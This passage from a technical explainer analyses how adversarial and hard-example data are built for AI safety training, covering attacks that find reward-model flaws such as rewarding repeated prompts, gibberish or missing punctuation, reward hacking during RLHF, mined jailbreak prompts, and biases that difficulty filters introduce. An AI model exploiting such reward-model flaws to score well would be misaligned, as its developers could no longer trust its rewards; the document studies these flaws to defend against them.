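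The threshold T is the average R1 score of responses the language model wrote to the same prompt before its adversarial training. C is a penalty large enough to make any response below the threshold a poor choice. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the second model's score has far more weight than the first's once a response has passed the threshold.

For example, suppose λ is 10, the threshold is 0.2 and the penalty is 25. A good answer that scores 1.0 from the first model and 0.9 from the second earns 1.0 − 9.0 = −8.0. A strange answer that scores 0.5 and −2.0 earns 0.5 + 20.0 = 20.5. An answer that scores 0.1 and −3.0 earns 0.1 − 25 = −24.9, because its first score is below the threshold. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the first model rates slightly above average and the second rates very badly.

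Maximising the disagreement alone would be less useful, because two reward models can give different scores, such as 5 and 3, to a response that both rate as good. A large λ steers the attacker away from those cases.

Not every response written during this process fools the first model, so a filter keeps only those that meet two conditions. R1 must exceed the threshold, and the disagreement, R1 − λR2, must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses (a z-score above 1.96). If disagreement followed a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of ordinary responses would meet the second condition.

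Each remaining response becomes the rejected response in a preference pair. The chosen response is an ordinary one that the first model scores above average but below the adversarial response. The first model therefore initially ranks every pair incorrectly, which makes the pairs hard samples that strongly affect training.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added the new pairs, and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and further rounds brought little benefit. Using more pairs made the resulting chat model worse. The researchers suspect that the adversarial responses are so similar to one another that a reward model trained on many of them overfits.

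In a simulated setting where another reward model stood in for human judgement, the full attack succeeded on 92.9% of the training prompts. A response counted as a success if it scored above average with the reward model under attack and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average with the stand-in. The success rate was 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% when the two reward models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold.

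The researchers also attacked three leading reward models. These attacks succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial response to another response but the judge preferred the other one. Human judges assessed about 50 pairs for each model.

| Reward model under attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
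| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Bukharin and colleagues summarise these results as success rates above 80%. Human judgements support that for two models, and the third falls short by much less than the margin of error. The Llama judge's 24% is harder to dismiss. The researchers argue that language models used as judges may overrate the same responses as the reward models. This is plausible, but it would also mean that automated judges can't easily verify this kind of data.

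The flaws differed between models. Skywork's reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. Llama-Nemotron's failed to penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4's rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, so a developer can't assume that pairs collected against one reward model will be hard for another.

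Training on the pairs made RLHF more stable. According to the paper's introduction, the new reward models allowed three times as many steps before reward hacking, but the detailed results show two to three times as many for real preference data. In the simulated setting, the best chat model trained with Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best one trained without it. The main benefit was that quality didn't collapse when training continued, so a developer who can tell when to stop would gain less from the method. The two rounds also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

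None of this shows that the reward model became better at judging safety. Its safety score on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, went from 85.4 to 85.1, while its overall score rose from 83.3 to 84.0 and its score for difficult chat comparisons rose from 61.2 to 64.0. The lack of improvement in safety is unsurprising, because the attacker looked for any response that the reward model overrated and mostly found bad writing. To find overrated harmful responses, a developer would probably have to run the attack on harmful prompts and use a second model that judges safety well.

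### Whether unusual responses are bad responses

No person reads the new pairs before training. The adversarial response is labeled "rejected" based on its source and the two reward models' scores. Bukharin and colleagues justify this by treating large disagreement between the two models as a sign that a response is out of distribution, meaning unlike the responses the reward models learned from. A reward model's score for such a response is unreliable. They add that a response far from the good examples in the training data is likely to be poor.

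Adv-RM could mislabel a good response. Most responses to the stop-sign request either refuse or list tools. A reply that declines to help but explains how to report a dangerous or badly placed sign would be unusual and arguably better than both. If the first reward model gave it a high score and the second a very low one, Adv-RM would label it "rejected".

In the simulated setting, the stand-in reward model gives every response a known quality score, so disagreement can be compared with quality directly. The correlation between the two was −0.05 among ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost useless for predicting their quality. Among adversarial responses it was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in quality (0.70² = 0.49). Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative only when it is large. For the same reason, they doubt the common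 practice of subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the reward during RLHF.

The stronger correlation may have another explanation. The attacker learned to write responses with a high R1, so when the two scores disagree widely, R2 is nearly always very low. The second reward model learned from labels from the same stand-in that measured quality, so if it learned reasonably well, its scores should correlate with the stand-in's whether or not the responses were unusual.

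The 16.4% success rate with equal weights supports this reading, because an attacker that optimized for disagreement without giving extra weight to a low score from the second model seldom found very low-quality responses. The labels seem to depend less on unusual responses being bad than on the second reward model being right when the first is wrong. This assumption is reasonable for responses that repeat the prompt or contain gibberish, but weaker for safety, where two reward models may disagree because they learned different policies.

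Human judgement is the most direct check on whether the adversarial responses are worse. People disagreed with the target reward model on every pair for Skywork, but on only 83% and 79% of pairs for the other two models. In the remaining pairs, they considered the adversarial response equally good or better. If those rates carried over to the training data, up to about a fifth of the pairs would have wrong or arbitrary labels. The actual rate could be quite different, since the training pairs came from attacks on smaller reward models and had passed the filter.

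The method can also miss bad responses that both reward models overrate, as its developers acknowledge. These responses produce no disagreement between the models, so the attacker has no incentive to generate them. Such shared errors are likely when both models are trained on the same data, as in the simulated setting, where only the order of the examples differed.

### Style and length can give the label away

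A reward model can learn the wrong features even when its training labels are correct. Training reinforces any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, and the method used to produce a response can introduce such features. Chae and colleagues point out that refusals tend to be short and often open with stock phrases, while harmful answers tend to be long and detailed. They also observed that answers obtained with jailbreak templates were often theatrical, and that combining a safety-trained model with an untrained one could produce broken sentences.

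A reward model could learn to prefer refusals to harmful answers by length alone. A model that ignores meaning and subtracts 0.01 points for every word would score a 40-word refusal 3.6 points higher than a 400-word harmful answer, and the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair would be only 0.03. On a dataset of such pairs, this model would look almost perfect without having learned anything about harm.

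SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so long responses don't score lower merely because they contain more tokens. A chat model can still learn to begin with a stock apology whenever a prompt looks dangerous.

NVIDIA's over-refusal pairs strongly counter the simple rule of preferring the shorter response. Their prompts are safe, and the long answer is chosen over the short refusal, so the rule gets each pair wrong, with a loss of 3.63. If the data contains equal numbers of these pairs and pairs in which the short refusal is chosen, the rule's average loss is 1.83. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so training would push the reward model away from judging by length alone.

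The reward model could still learn to prefer a refusal whenever the prompt looks harmful and an answer whenever it doesn't. This rule ranks every pair in NVIDIA's design correctly without checking whether the answer is dangerous. It couldn't distinguish a partial answer that leaves out the harmful details from one that includes them, and it would score a refusal too highly when a harmless prompt looks like a jailbreak. NVIDIA's two jailbreak datasets supply harmful prompts, while its safe prompts come from a general safety dataset, so the reward model may see few harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks and could correct the second error.

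The safety pairs for NVIDIA's reward model never compare two refusals. This gap would show up during RLHF. For each prompt, the reward model compares 16 responses from the chat model, each with the next and the last with the first. A reasonably safe chat model will refuse most harmful requests, so many of these comparisons are between two refusals.

A reward model might also tell good responses from bad ones by traces of the instructions used to produce them. NVIDIA generated its good refusals by adding a safety wrapper to the prompt, and its over-refusals by adding an instruction to refuse. If the good refusals are warmer and offer alternatives while the over-refusals are curt, a reward model can tell them apart without using the user's request. Similarly, an answer written under a role-play template may stay in character even though the request given to the reward model contains no role-play.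 Asking directly for some of the harmful answers helps because those answers carry no trace of a template. NVIDIA doesn't report what share of the harmful answers came from each method.

Using five generators makes it harder for the reward model to associate one model's habits with bad responses. It would remove the association completely only if each generator wrote the same share of the safe responses as of the harmful ones, and models differ greatly in how often they produce harmful answers. Figures from Chae and colleagues illustrate this, though NVIDIA may have used different models. If a developer sent the same plain requests to Llama and Mistral, pooled the responses, and sorted them by safety, Mistral would have written 93% of the harmful responses but only 43% of the safe ones, so its style would be evidence that a response is harmful.

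Jailbreak templates succeeded much more often on Mistral, so using them would make the imbalance slightly worse, with Mistral writing 97% of the harmful responses. RAAI had almost the same success rate on both models and would bring Mistral's share down to 49%. A simpler solution is to take both responses in a pair from the same model, as Chae and colleagues did. According to the appendix, NVIDIA pools candidates and draws from them at random, so the chosen and rejected responses can come from different models.

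Each recipe therefore prevents a shortcut that the other allows. Chae and colleagues prevent the reward from depending on which model wrote a response, but all their pairs favour the refusal. NVIDIA balances refusals and answers but lets the model that writes the response and the prompting method vary with the label. A developer could combine the two recipes by having one model write all four kinds of response and matching the lengths of the two responses in each pair where possible.

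It is uncertain how much these shortcuts matter in practice. NVIDIA removed one by showing the reward model each pair in both orders, so that position could not predict the label, but it reports no similar test for style. The closest evidence is the 41.7% result for Mistral, which became more harmful after training on pairs from the method prone to broken sentences. That would make sense if Mistral had learned to avoid bad grammar instead of harmful content. But pairs from the same method greatly improved Alpaca, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

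Adv-RM has a different form of this risk because ordinary responses are always chosen and the attacker's always rejected, so any pattern specific to the attacker's responses predicts the label perfectly. This is sometimes intended, since a reward model should learn not to reward missing punctuation or gibberish. But the model may learn only to penalise those particular flaws, which would fit the finding that using more than about 1,000 pairs did harm.

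Before training the reward model, a developer could check for shortcuts by training a simple classifier to predict which refusals in the dataset are chosen and which are rejected, without seeing the prompts. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends mainly on the request, so the classifier should do little better than chance once any words that identify the topic are removed. If it does much better, the wording of the refusals reveals the label.

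## How items the model already answers correctly are removed

A jailbreak prompt that works on one model may fail on the model being trained. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* tested 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and found that 2,607 of them drew no harmful response in 64 attempts each. Training on those prompts would mostly teach the model to do what it already does. Developers therefore measure how hard each item is for their own model and remove the easy ones, whether the items are prompts, preference pairs or labelled examples for a guard model.

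### Why easy items teach little

In a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the influence of a preference pair depends on its margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The slope of the loss gives each pair a weight:

weight = 1 − sigmoid(margin)

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 points has a weight of 0.88. The weight is 0.5 if the scores are equal, and only 0.018 if the model ranks the pair correctly by 4 points. It would take 49 of those easy pairs to match the weight of one pair ranked wrongly by 2 points. In a dataset of 950 easy pairs and 50 hard ones with these margins, the hard pairs would account for 72% of the total weight.

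The Bradley-Terry loss therefore does part of the filter's job by itself, and removing easy pairs mainly saves computing time. A filter can add more in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO's loss has the same form, but it scores a response by how much more likely the response has become since training began:

score = β × log(current probability / probability at the start)

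The constant β sets the scale of the scores. At the first step the two probabilities are equal, so every score is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5, however easy the pair is.

In reinforcement learning, an easy item can contribute nothing at all. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model write a group of n responses to each prompt and gives each response a reward. It then compares each response with the rest of its group:

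advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the developer has paid for n responses that teach the model nothing. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. If the pass rate is p and the responses are independent, the group contains both kinds with probability

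1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

| Pass rate | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 80% or 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 90% or 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 95% or 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 99% or 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 100% or 0% | 0% | 0% |

NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* with groups of 16 responses per task. At that size, a task with a 99% pass rate gives a learning signal about 15% of the time, so the model has to write about 108 responses for each useful group.

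The table also shows that a prompt can be useful even if its pass rate is not close to 50%. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, calculate that more than half of groups of eight are mixed at any pass rate between about 8% and 92%. *ThinkPrior* (2026) adds up the squared advantages and shows that a mixed group carries the same total signal whatever the mix. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.47 and each incorrect response gets −0.35. If four are correct, the advantages are 0.94 and −0.94. The squares add up to 7 in both cases, so difficulty affects how often a prompt produces a mixed group, but not the total signal in that group.

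### Which items each rule keeps

Developers use several filtering rules, which differ most on items that the model always gets wrong. If a developer samples eight rollouts per item, four common rules would select items as follows.

| Correct rollouts | Keep only errors | Drop items always right | Keep mixed outcomes | Keep pass rates of 20–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | keep | keep | drop | drop |
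| 1 of 8 | drop | keep | keep | drop |
| 4 of 8 | drop | keep | keep | keep |
| 7 of 8 | drop | keep | keep | drop |
| 8 of 8 | drop | drop | drop | drop |

The simplest rule is to keep only the items the model gets wrong, which requires only one answer per item. In one stage of training a guard model, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, instead sampled three labels for each training example and skipped the examples that the model got right all three times. If all three labels were wrong, they trained the model on written reasoning that led to the correct label. If one or two were right, they paired correct and incorrect rollouts as preference data for DPO.

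The guard model's average F1 score rose from 0.860 to 0.864 after training on the examples it always got wrong, then to 0.878 after DPO on the mixed ones. F1 combines the share of harmful items the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Mixed examples may be more useful, but the two stages also used different training methods, and DPO started from the already improved model.

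For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA measured the model's pass rate on each task for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, including mathematics, coding and tool use, and removed only the tasks with a pass rate of 100%. Tasks that the model never solved could stay, since a better version of the model might solve them later.

NVIDIA arranged the remaining tasks in a curriculum from easy to hard. For each subject, it chose a target pass rate and sampled tasks whose pass rates followed a bell curve around that target. The target fell steadily during training, while each subject's share of a batch stayed fixed. In a comparison with the same mix of subjects, random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning the harder ones effectively. None of the task types NVIDIA lists for this stage concerns safety, so the result is weak evidence about the best order for jailbreak prompts.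 *Self-Mined Hardness* instead trained on the hardest prompts first.

In GRPO, the natural rule is to keep only prompts that the model answers correctly some of the time. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system tested on mathematics, does this through dynamic sampling. It generates a group of answers for each prompt, discards any group that is all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. The model reached the same performance faster with this rule.

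The saving is smaller than it looks if one counts only training steps. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that a system with dynamic sampling may go through several times as many sampling steps as learning steps. If a developer keeps sampling one prompt until it has produced both a correct and an incorrect response, the expected number of responses is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

This comes to about 10 at a pass rate of 10% and 100 at a pass rate of 1%. A narrower band reduces the waste. *DRIFT* (2026) treats pass rates from 20% to 80% as the range where GRPO reliably gets a signal. This range is cautious, since even at a pass rate of 10%, more than half of all groups of eight contain both passes and failures.

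Discarding uniform groups also changes what the model learns from the rest. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that on prompts with a pass rate below 50%, dynamic sampling strengthens the push away from incorrect responses more than the push towards correct ones. At a pass rate of 5%, a correct response is almost certain to be in a mixed group, so the filter hardly changes its average advantage. An incorrect response is in a mixed group of eight only if at least one of the other seven is correct, which happens 30% of the time. Training only on mixed groups therefore makes the average penalty for an incorrect response about 3.3 times as large. On a difficult jailbreak prompt, the model would mainly learn to avoid the particular harmful answers it gave, and may still give other harmful answers.

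*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling, arguing that it can discard good responses and then reward a poor one for being slightly better than the rest. This objection may not apply to DAPO's original rule, because the paper's example removes the correct responses to a prompt and keeps the inferior ones, whereas DAPO discards whole groups. The paper also objects to the amount of computation that dynamic sampling requires, and this objection does apply to DAPO.

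Some rewards have more than two values, and a developer can then require a minimum difference between them. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, trained reasoning models to write a short safety analysis before answering a risky request. They took 20,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled four responses to each, and kept a prompt only if

highest reward − lowest reward ≥ δ

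The best and worst responses became a preference pair for DPO. The reward is highest for safe answers with a safety analysis, followed by safe answers without one, unsafe answers with one, and unsafe answers without one. Safe answers with an analysis earn up to 2 extra points for thorough safety reasoning.

Answers can differ in reward without differing in safety. Suppose the four types of answer have base rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With δ at 2, the filter could keep a prompt whose four answers are all safe, because one has a much better analysis than another. With δ at 1, it could keep a prompt whose answers are all unsafe and label one of them "chosen". A developer can prevent this by also requiring the chosen response to be safe. DPO on the filtered pairs lowered the average attack success rate of four models on jailbreak tests from 11.7% to 7.8%, but how much the filter contributed is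 unclear because there was no comparison with unfiltered pairs.

Items can also stay in the training set with different weights. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a guard model that reasons before giving a label. They sampled k outputs for each training example, kept the examples with both correct and incorrect outputs, and used one output of each kind as a preference pair. Each pair received the weight

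weight = 1 + Norm(number incorrect − number correct, γ)

Norm rescales the difference to between −γ and γ. With γ set to 0.2, the weights range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the hardest example counts at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest. If k were 4 and the rescaling were linear, examples with one, two and three errors would have weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

The training set of about 127,000 examples yielded 15,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23,000 for the 1-billion-parameter one. Some of these pairs came from three extra models, which were each trained on a different part of the data and failed on different examples. For the larger model, DPO on its own hard samples raised the average F1 score from 83.34% to 83.59%, and adding the extra models' samples raised it to 84.04%. Adding more varied hard samples seems to have helped at least as much as using hard samples at all, although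 both gains are small. *GuardReasoner* does not test the same pairs with equal weights, so the effect of the weights is unknown.

### Mining hard prompts with 64 rollouts

*Self-Mined Hardness* applies the mixed-outcome rule to chat models and reports what the rule removes. It starts with 5,000 prompts from the adversarial harmful part of WildJailbreak. The target model writes 64 responses to each prompt, and three guard models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3) classify every response. A response counts as harmful if at least two guard models classify it as harmful. This takes 320,000 responses and 960,000 classifications for each target model.

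| Outcome of 64 rollouts | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Always harmful | 5 | 8 |
| Sometimes harmful (eligible) | 2,388 | 2,488 |

More than half of the prompts never worked on the larger model, even though WildJailbreak labels all of them as adversarial and harmful. Some probably failed because the model had learned to refuse them. Others may be mislabelled because rewriting removed the harmful request, and the filter usefully discards those too.

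For each eligible prompt, the researchers picked one of the model's own non-harmful responses at random as the training target. This explains why the model learns so little from prompts that rarely elicit harmful responses. Training on a random sample of its own responses would, on average, leave the model unchanged. It learns here only because the sample excludes harmful responses, and if just one response in 64 was harmful, the other 63 are almost what the model would have written anyway. Other things being equal, the average shift towards safe responses is proportional to the harmful rate, so the model learns about 32 times as much from a prompt with a 50% harmful rate as from one with a rate of 1 in 64.

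Most eligible prompts had low harmful rates. On the larger model, 741 of the 2,388 had a harmful rate below 5%, and only 239 had one of 60% or more. The researchers sorted the prompts from hardest to easiest and reported results after training on the harder half. This put the cutoff at a harmful rate of about 9% for the larger model and 12.5% for the smaller one. Of the 1,194 prompts below the larger model's cutoff, 39% had succeeded exactly once. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the cutoff after looking at these distributions, so it is not an independently tested threshold.

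### Why prompts that always fail are dropped too

The mining procedure discards the hardest prompts, those that always draw a harmful response, along with the easy ones. It has to discard the hardest prompts because the model has produced no safe response to use as a target. DPO on a model's own rollouts has the same problem, since there is no response to label "chosen". In GRPO, all the responses to such a prompt get the same low reward, so their advantages are zero, just as they would be if all the responses were safe.

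The problem does not arise when the correct response comes from a source other than the model. A preference pair for a reward model already contains both responses, so a pair that the model always ranks wrongly has a large weight. Adv-RM deliberately builds such pairs. DT-Guard could likewise train on examples its model always mislabelled, because the dataset supplied the correct label and the reasoning behind it.

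For chat models, *Self-Mined Hardness* suggests having a safer model write a response and the target model rewrite it in its own style. The three judges would then check the result. The paper does not test this method, which would have added only five prompts for Llama-3-8B.

Other models fail much more consistently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained open reasoning models on harmful prompts and found that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. The smaller number of rollouts explains little of the difference, so the choice of model and prompts must matter more. Judging by the published distribution of harmful rates for Llama-3-8B, only about 70 of the 5,000 prompts (1.4%) would have produced only harmful responses in eight rollouts.

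When so many groups are uniform, dropping them removes much of the most dangerous material. Keeping them in ordinary GRPO may not help either. GRPO often includes a bonus for varied responses, which still applies when the advantages are zero. Chen and colleagues observed that harmful responses to difficult prompts stayed common and became more varied.

They address this by giving the model a safe reference response to each harmful prompt and training it to make that response more likely, alongside GRPO. On HarmBench, a public test of harmful requests, the harmful rate of Qwen3-4B was 38.2% before training, 32.6% after ordinary GRPO, and 3.2% with the full system. The full system also changes the rewards and filters individual responses, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reference responses alone. But the reference responses do push the model toward a safe answer when every response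 in a group is unsafe, which GRPO alone does not.

### How many rollouts a difficulty score needs

"Never harmful" means only that no harmful response appeared in the sample. If a prompt's true rate of harmful responses is h and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing none in K rollouts is (1 − h)^K.

| True harmful rate | No failure in 4 rollouts | No failure in 8 rollouts | No failure in 64 rollouts |
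|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 0.1% |

A filter with 64 rollouts would discard more than half of all prompts with a true harmful rate of 1%, and one with four rollouts would discard nearly all of them. The model learns little from such prompts in one training pass, but an attacker who sent one of them 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

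After 64 rollouts without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the harmful rate is below about 4.6%. After four, the limit is 53%. *Self-Mined Hardness* uses four rollouts for adversarial benign prompts, which is enough because it doesn't rank those prompts by difficulty.

Using fewer rollouts is still sensible if the aim is to find the hardest prompts. A rough calculation from the harmful rates published for Llama-3-8B suggests that four rollouts per prompt, a sixteenth as many, would have identified about 900 of the 2,388 eligible prompts, including about two thirds of those with a harmful rate of at least 10%. But the scores would be crude. With DT-Guard's three rollouts, an example that the guard model gets right half the time has a one-in-eight chance of appearing always right and the same chance of appearing always wrong.

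More rollouts also give the judges more chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly labeled 1% of harmless responses as harmful, with each error independent of the others, a prompt that never draws a harmful response would have a 47% chance of at least one false alarm in 64 rollouts, which would make it eligible. A majority vote of three judges should reduce false alarms, but the roughly 470 prompts that succeeded exactly once are the most likely to be eligible by mistake. Requiring several harmful responses, as the cutoff of about 9% does in effect, is a better safeguard than adding rollouts alone.

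Even well above the minimum, the ranking is approximate. A prompt with six harmful responses in 64 has a measured rate of 9.4%, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Many prompts near the cutoff could therefore easily have fallen on the other side.

Duncun and colleagues address part of this problem by recording how many attempts lie behind each score. They start from a prior assumption equivalent to half a success and half a failure, then add the observed results. After f failures and no successes, the estimated pass rate is

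1 / (2(f + 1))

The same formula gives an estimated harmful rate of 10% after four safe responses, 5.6% after eight, and 0.8% after 64, whereas the raw rate is zero each time. In experiments on mathematics problems, replacing such estimates with the latest raw pass rate lowered average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

### Why hardness must be measured again

A difficulty score applies only to one model at one point in its training. In the Llama experiment, the same 5,000 prompts produced different eligible sets for two models from the same family. Each training update also changes the model, which is why *LEEPS* (2026), a method for choosing prompts in reinforcement learning, calls a prompt trivial only "at that training step".

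If a jailbreak prompt initially draws harmful responses 30% of the time, about 94% of groups of eight responses will contain both safe and harmful ones. Once training has lowered that rate to 1%, fewer than 8% of groups will. *DAPO* reports that the number of problems its model always solved kept rising during training, so a list filtered only at the start would supply fewer useful groups over time.

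*Self-Mined Hardness* measured each prompt's difficulty only once, before training. By the middle of the list, the model had learned from hundreds of harder prompts, and some of the remaining ones had probably become easy. Rescoring halfway through could have made it possible to replace the easy prompts with ones that were still hard.

Developers differ in how often they remeasure pass rates. NVIDIA waited until progress levelled off, then measured every task with the best model so far and built a new curriculum. DAPO gets a new measurement from each group of responses, but only after generating them. Duncun and colleagues use past results to predict which prompts will give mixed outcomes, and on mathematics their method needed 29.6% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling while reaching higher accuracy. Because it keeps running totals, however, its estimates can lag behind the model's improvement.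 If a prompt has 64 early failures and the improved model then succeeds eight times in a row, the estimated pass rate is still only 12%. Giving older results less weight would let the estimate catch up sooner.

A developer who compares old scores with new ones may see progress on the hard prompts and decline on the easy ones even when the model has not changed. Prompts chosen for their high harmful rates tend to score lower the next time, because some of them scored high by chance, and a prompt with a recorded harmful rate of zero can only score the same or higher. Sampling fresh responses from both the old and the new model avoids this error. The test should include some of the discarded prompts, since later training can make a model vulnerable again to attacks it once resisted.

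## What the filter does to the training distribution

The prompts that survive a difficulty filter do not represent the prompts a model receives in use, and a model trained on them can learn unintended behaviors. Suppose a guard model labels 100,000 prompts, 10% of which are harmful. It misses 10% of the harmful prompts and falsely flags 2% of the benign ones. If its developer keeps only the prompts the model mislabeled, the filtered set contains 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,800 benign ones, so the harmful share rises from 10% to about 36%.

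### Harmful prompts become more common

| | Harmful | Benign | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Prompts the guard model gets wrong | 1,000 | 1,800 | 36% |

The harmful share rises from 10% to 36% because the guard model fails on harmful prompts at five times the rate at which it fails on benign ones. In terms of odds:

odds of harm among errors = odds of harm among all prompts × (miss rate / false-flag rate)

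Here, the filter raises the ratio of harmful to benign prompts from 1:9 to 5:9. A filter can also lower that ratio. An oversensitive guard model that missed 2% of harmful prompts and falsely flagged 10% of benign ones would leave 200 harmful prompts and 9,000 benign ones, so about 2% of the remaining prompts would be harmful.

A new guard model trained only on the old guard model's errors learns these proportions, so it will misclassify ordinary traffic. For example, if one in five prompts of a borderline type is harmful before filtering, and the old model's error rates apply to that type too, 56% of the retained prompts of that type will be harmful. A new model that flags anything with an estimated risk above 50% will then flag every prompt of that type, although four in five are harmless before filtering.

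Data for a chat model can be even more lopsided. If the developer collects only jailbreak prompts that succeeded, every example is harmful, so the model gets no examples of when to help.

### Old clues point the wrong way

The old guard model mislabeled all 2,800 retained prompts. Since there are only two labels, reversing its answers would label every retained prompt correctly, but would be right on only 2.8% of the full 100,000 prompts.

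A newly trained model is unlikely to reverse all of the old guard model's judgments, but it can reverse how it treats particular clues. Suppose 1,000 prompts use role-play, 800 of them are harmful, and the old model flags all 1,000. The filter drops the 800 that were correctly flagged and keeps the 200 benign ones that were wrongly flagged, so role-play perfectly predicts that a prompt is benign in the filtered data. A model trained on this data could let through role-play attacks that the old model caught.

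The same applies to a reward model trained only on preference pairs it ranks wrongly, because changing the sign of every score would fix every pair. Adv-RM avoids this by adding its hard pairs to the original preference data. A looser filter also weakens the effect. If the filter keeps an item after the old model gives one wrong answer in eight, the old model is usually right about some of the retained items, so reversing its answers no longer gives a perfect score.

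*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports what looks like this reversal in ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool particular models. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives a score of about 33%. In two of the three rounds, the target model was RoBERTa-large. The researchers trained a fresh copy of RoBERTa-large on two older datasets and tested it on those rounds. Most models performed at chance, but this one scored markedly below it. A model that merely lacked the relevant skill would score at about chance, so the clues this one relied on must have led to the wrong answer more often than guessing would. The study covered only test sets, so it doesn't show how training on such data changes a model.

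### Wrong labels accumulate

A filter based on errors cannot distinguish a model's mistake from a mistake in the dataset. Let e be the share of items with a wrong label and a the model's true accuracy. With two possible labels, the filter keeps an item whenever the model and the label disagree, which happens in two cases:

- The label is wrong and the model is right, with probability ea.
- The label is right and the model is wrong, with probability (1 − e)(1 − a).

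If both are wrong, they agree and the filter drops the item. The mislabelled share of the retained items is therefore

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Wrong labels in the full dataset | Model 90% accurate | Model 95% accurate | Model 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 9% | 33% |
| 2% | 16% | 28% | 67% |
| 5% | 32% | 50% | 84% |

The problem gets worse as the model improves, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes but still disagrees with the wrong labels. Once its error rate equals the label error rate, half of the retained items are mislabelled. Even the bottom row may understate the problem for safety data, because human reviewers disputed more than a quarter of the labels they checked in WildGuardMix.

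The formula assumes that model errors and label errors are independent, so that the model is as accurate on mislabelled items as on the rest. This is probably false, because ambiguous prompts confuse both models and annotators. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong and the model is 95% accurate overall but only 50% accurate on the mislabelled items. The mislabelled share of the retained items is then 20% instead of 28%, which is still ten times the share in the full dataset.

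The result is more worrying if 2% of the labels in the guard model example are randomly wrong. The guard model, which is 97.2% accurate, now disagrees with the label on 4,688 prompts, of which 1,944 (41%) are mislabelled. Most of these are benign prompts labelled harmful, because benign prompts are much more common. Of the 2,744 retained prompts labelled harmful, 1,764 (64%) are actually benign. Training on these mislabelled prompts would teach the new guard model to flag harmless requests.

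For a chat model, whose hard prompts usually depend on a judge's verdicts instead of stored labels, the judge's mistakes play the same part.

Research on an older filter supports the trend in the table. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) studied AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, using features from a larger model, and has them predict the labels of the rest. It removes the items that the classifiers most reliably get right, then repeats the process on what is left. On SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, human accuracy was 88.1% before filtering. It fell to 82.3% after filtering with features from the weakest of three larger models, 80.3% with the middle one and 77.8% with the strongest.

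Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in annotator agreement. Five people had labelled each test item in SNLI and in a similar dataset, MNLI. Agreement was consistently high on the items that AFLite removed in its first pass, whichever of 18 models supplied the features. Among the items that survived, agreement fell as the models got stronger. A hard set therefore contains an unusual number of items on which people disagree. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were mislabelled, ambiguous or only difficult, so the decline in agreement does not measure label errors.

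In one experiment that seems to go the other way, Le Bras and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the labels in artificial data, and AFLite removed most of the flipped items. They had also added features that gave the label away, probably including the flipped labels. If so, the classifiers predicted the wrong labels, and the filter dropped those items as easy. Filtering with a guard model could also drop mislabeled items if the guard model was trained on data with the same systematic mistakes.

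### Over-refusal after training on hard prompts

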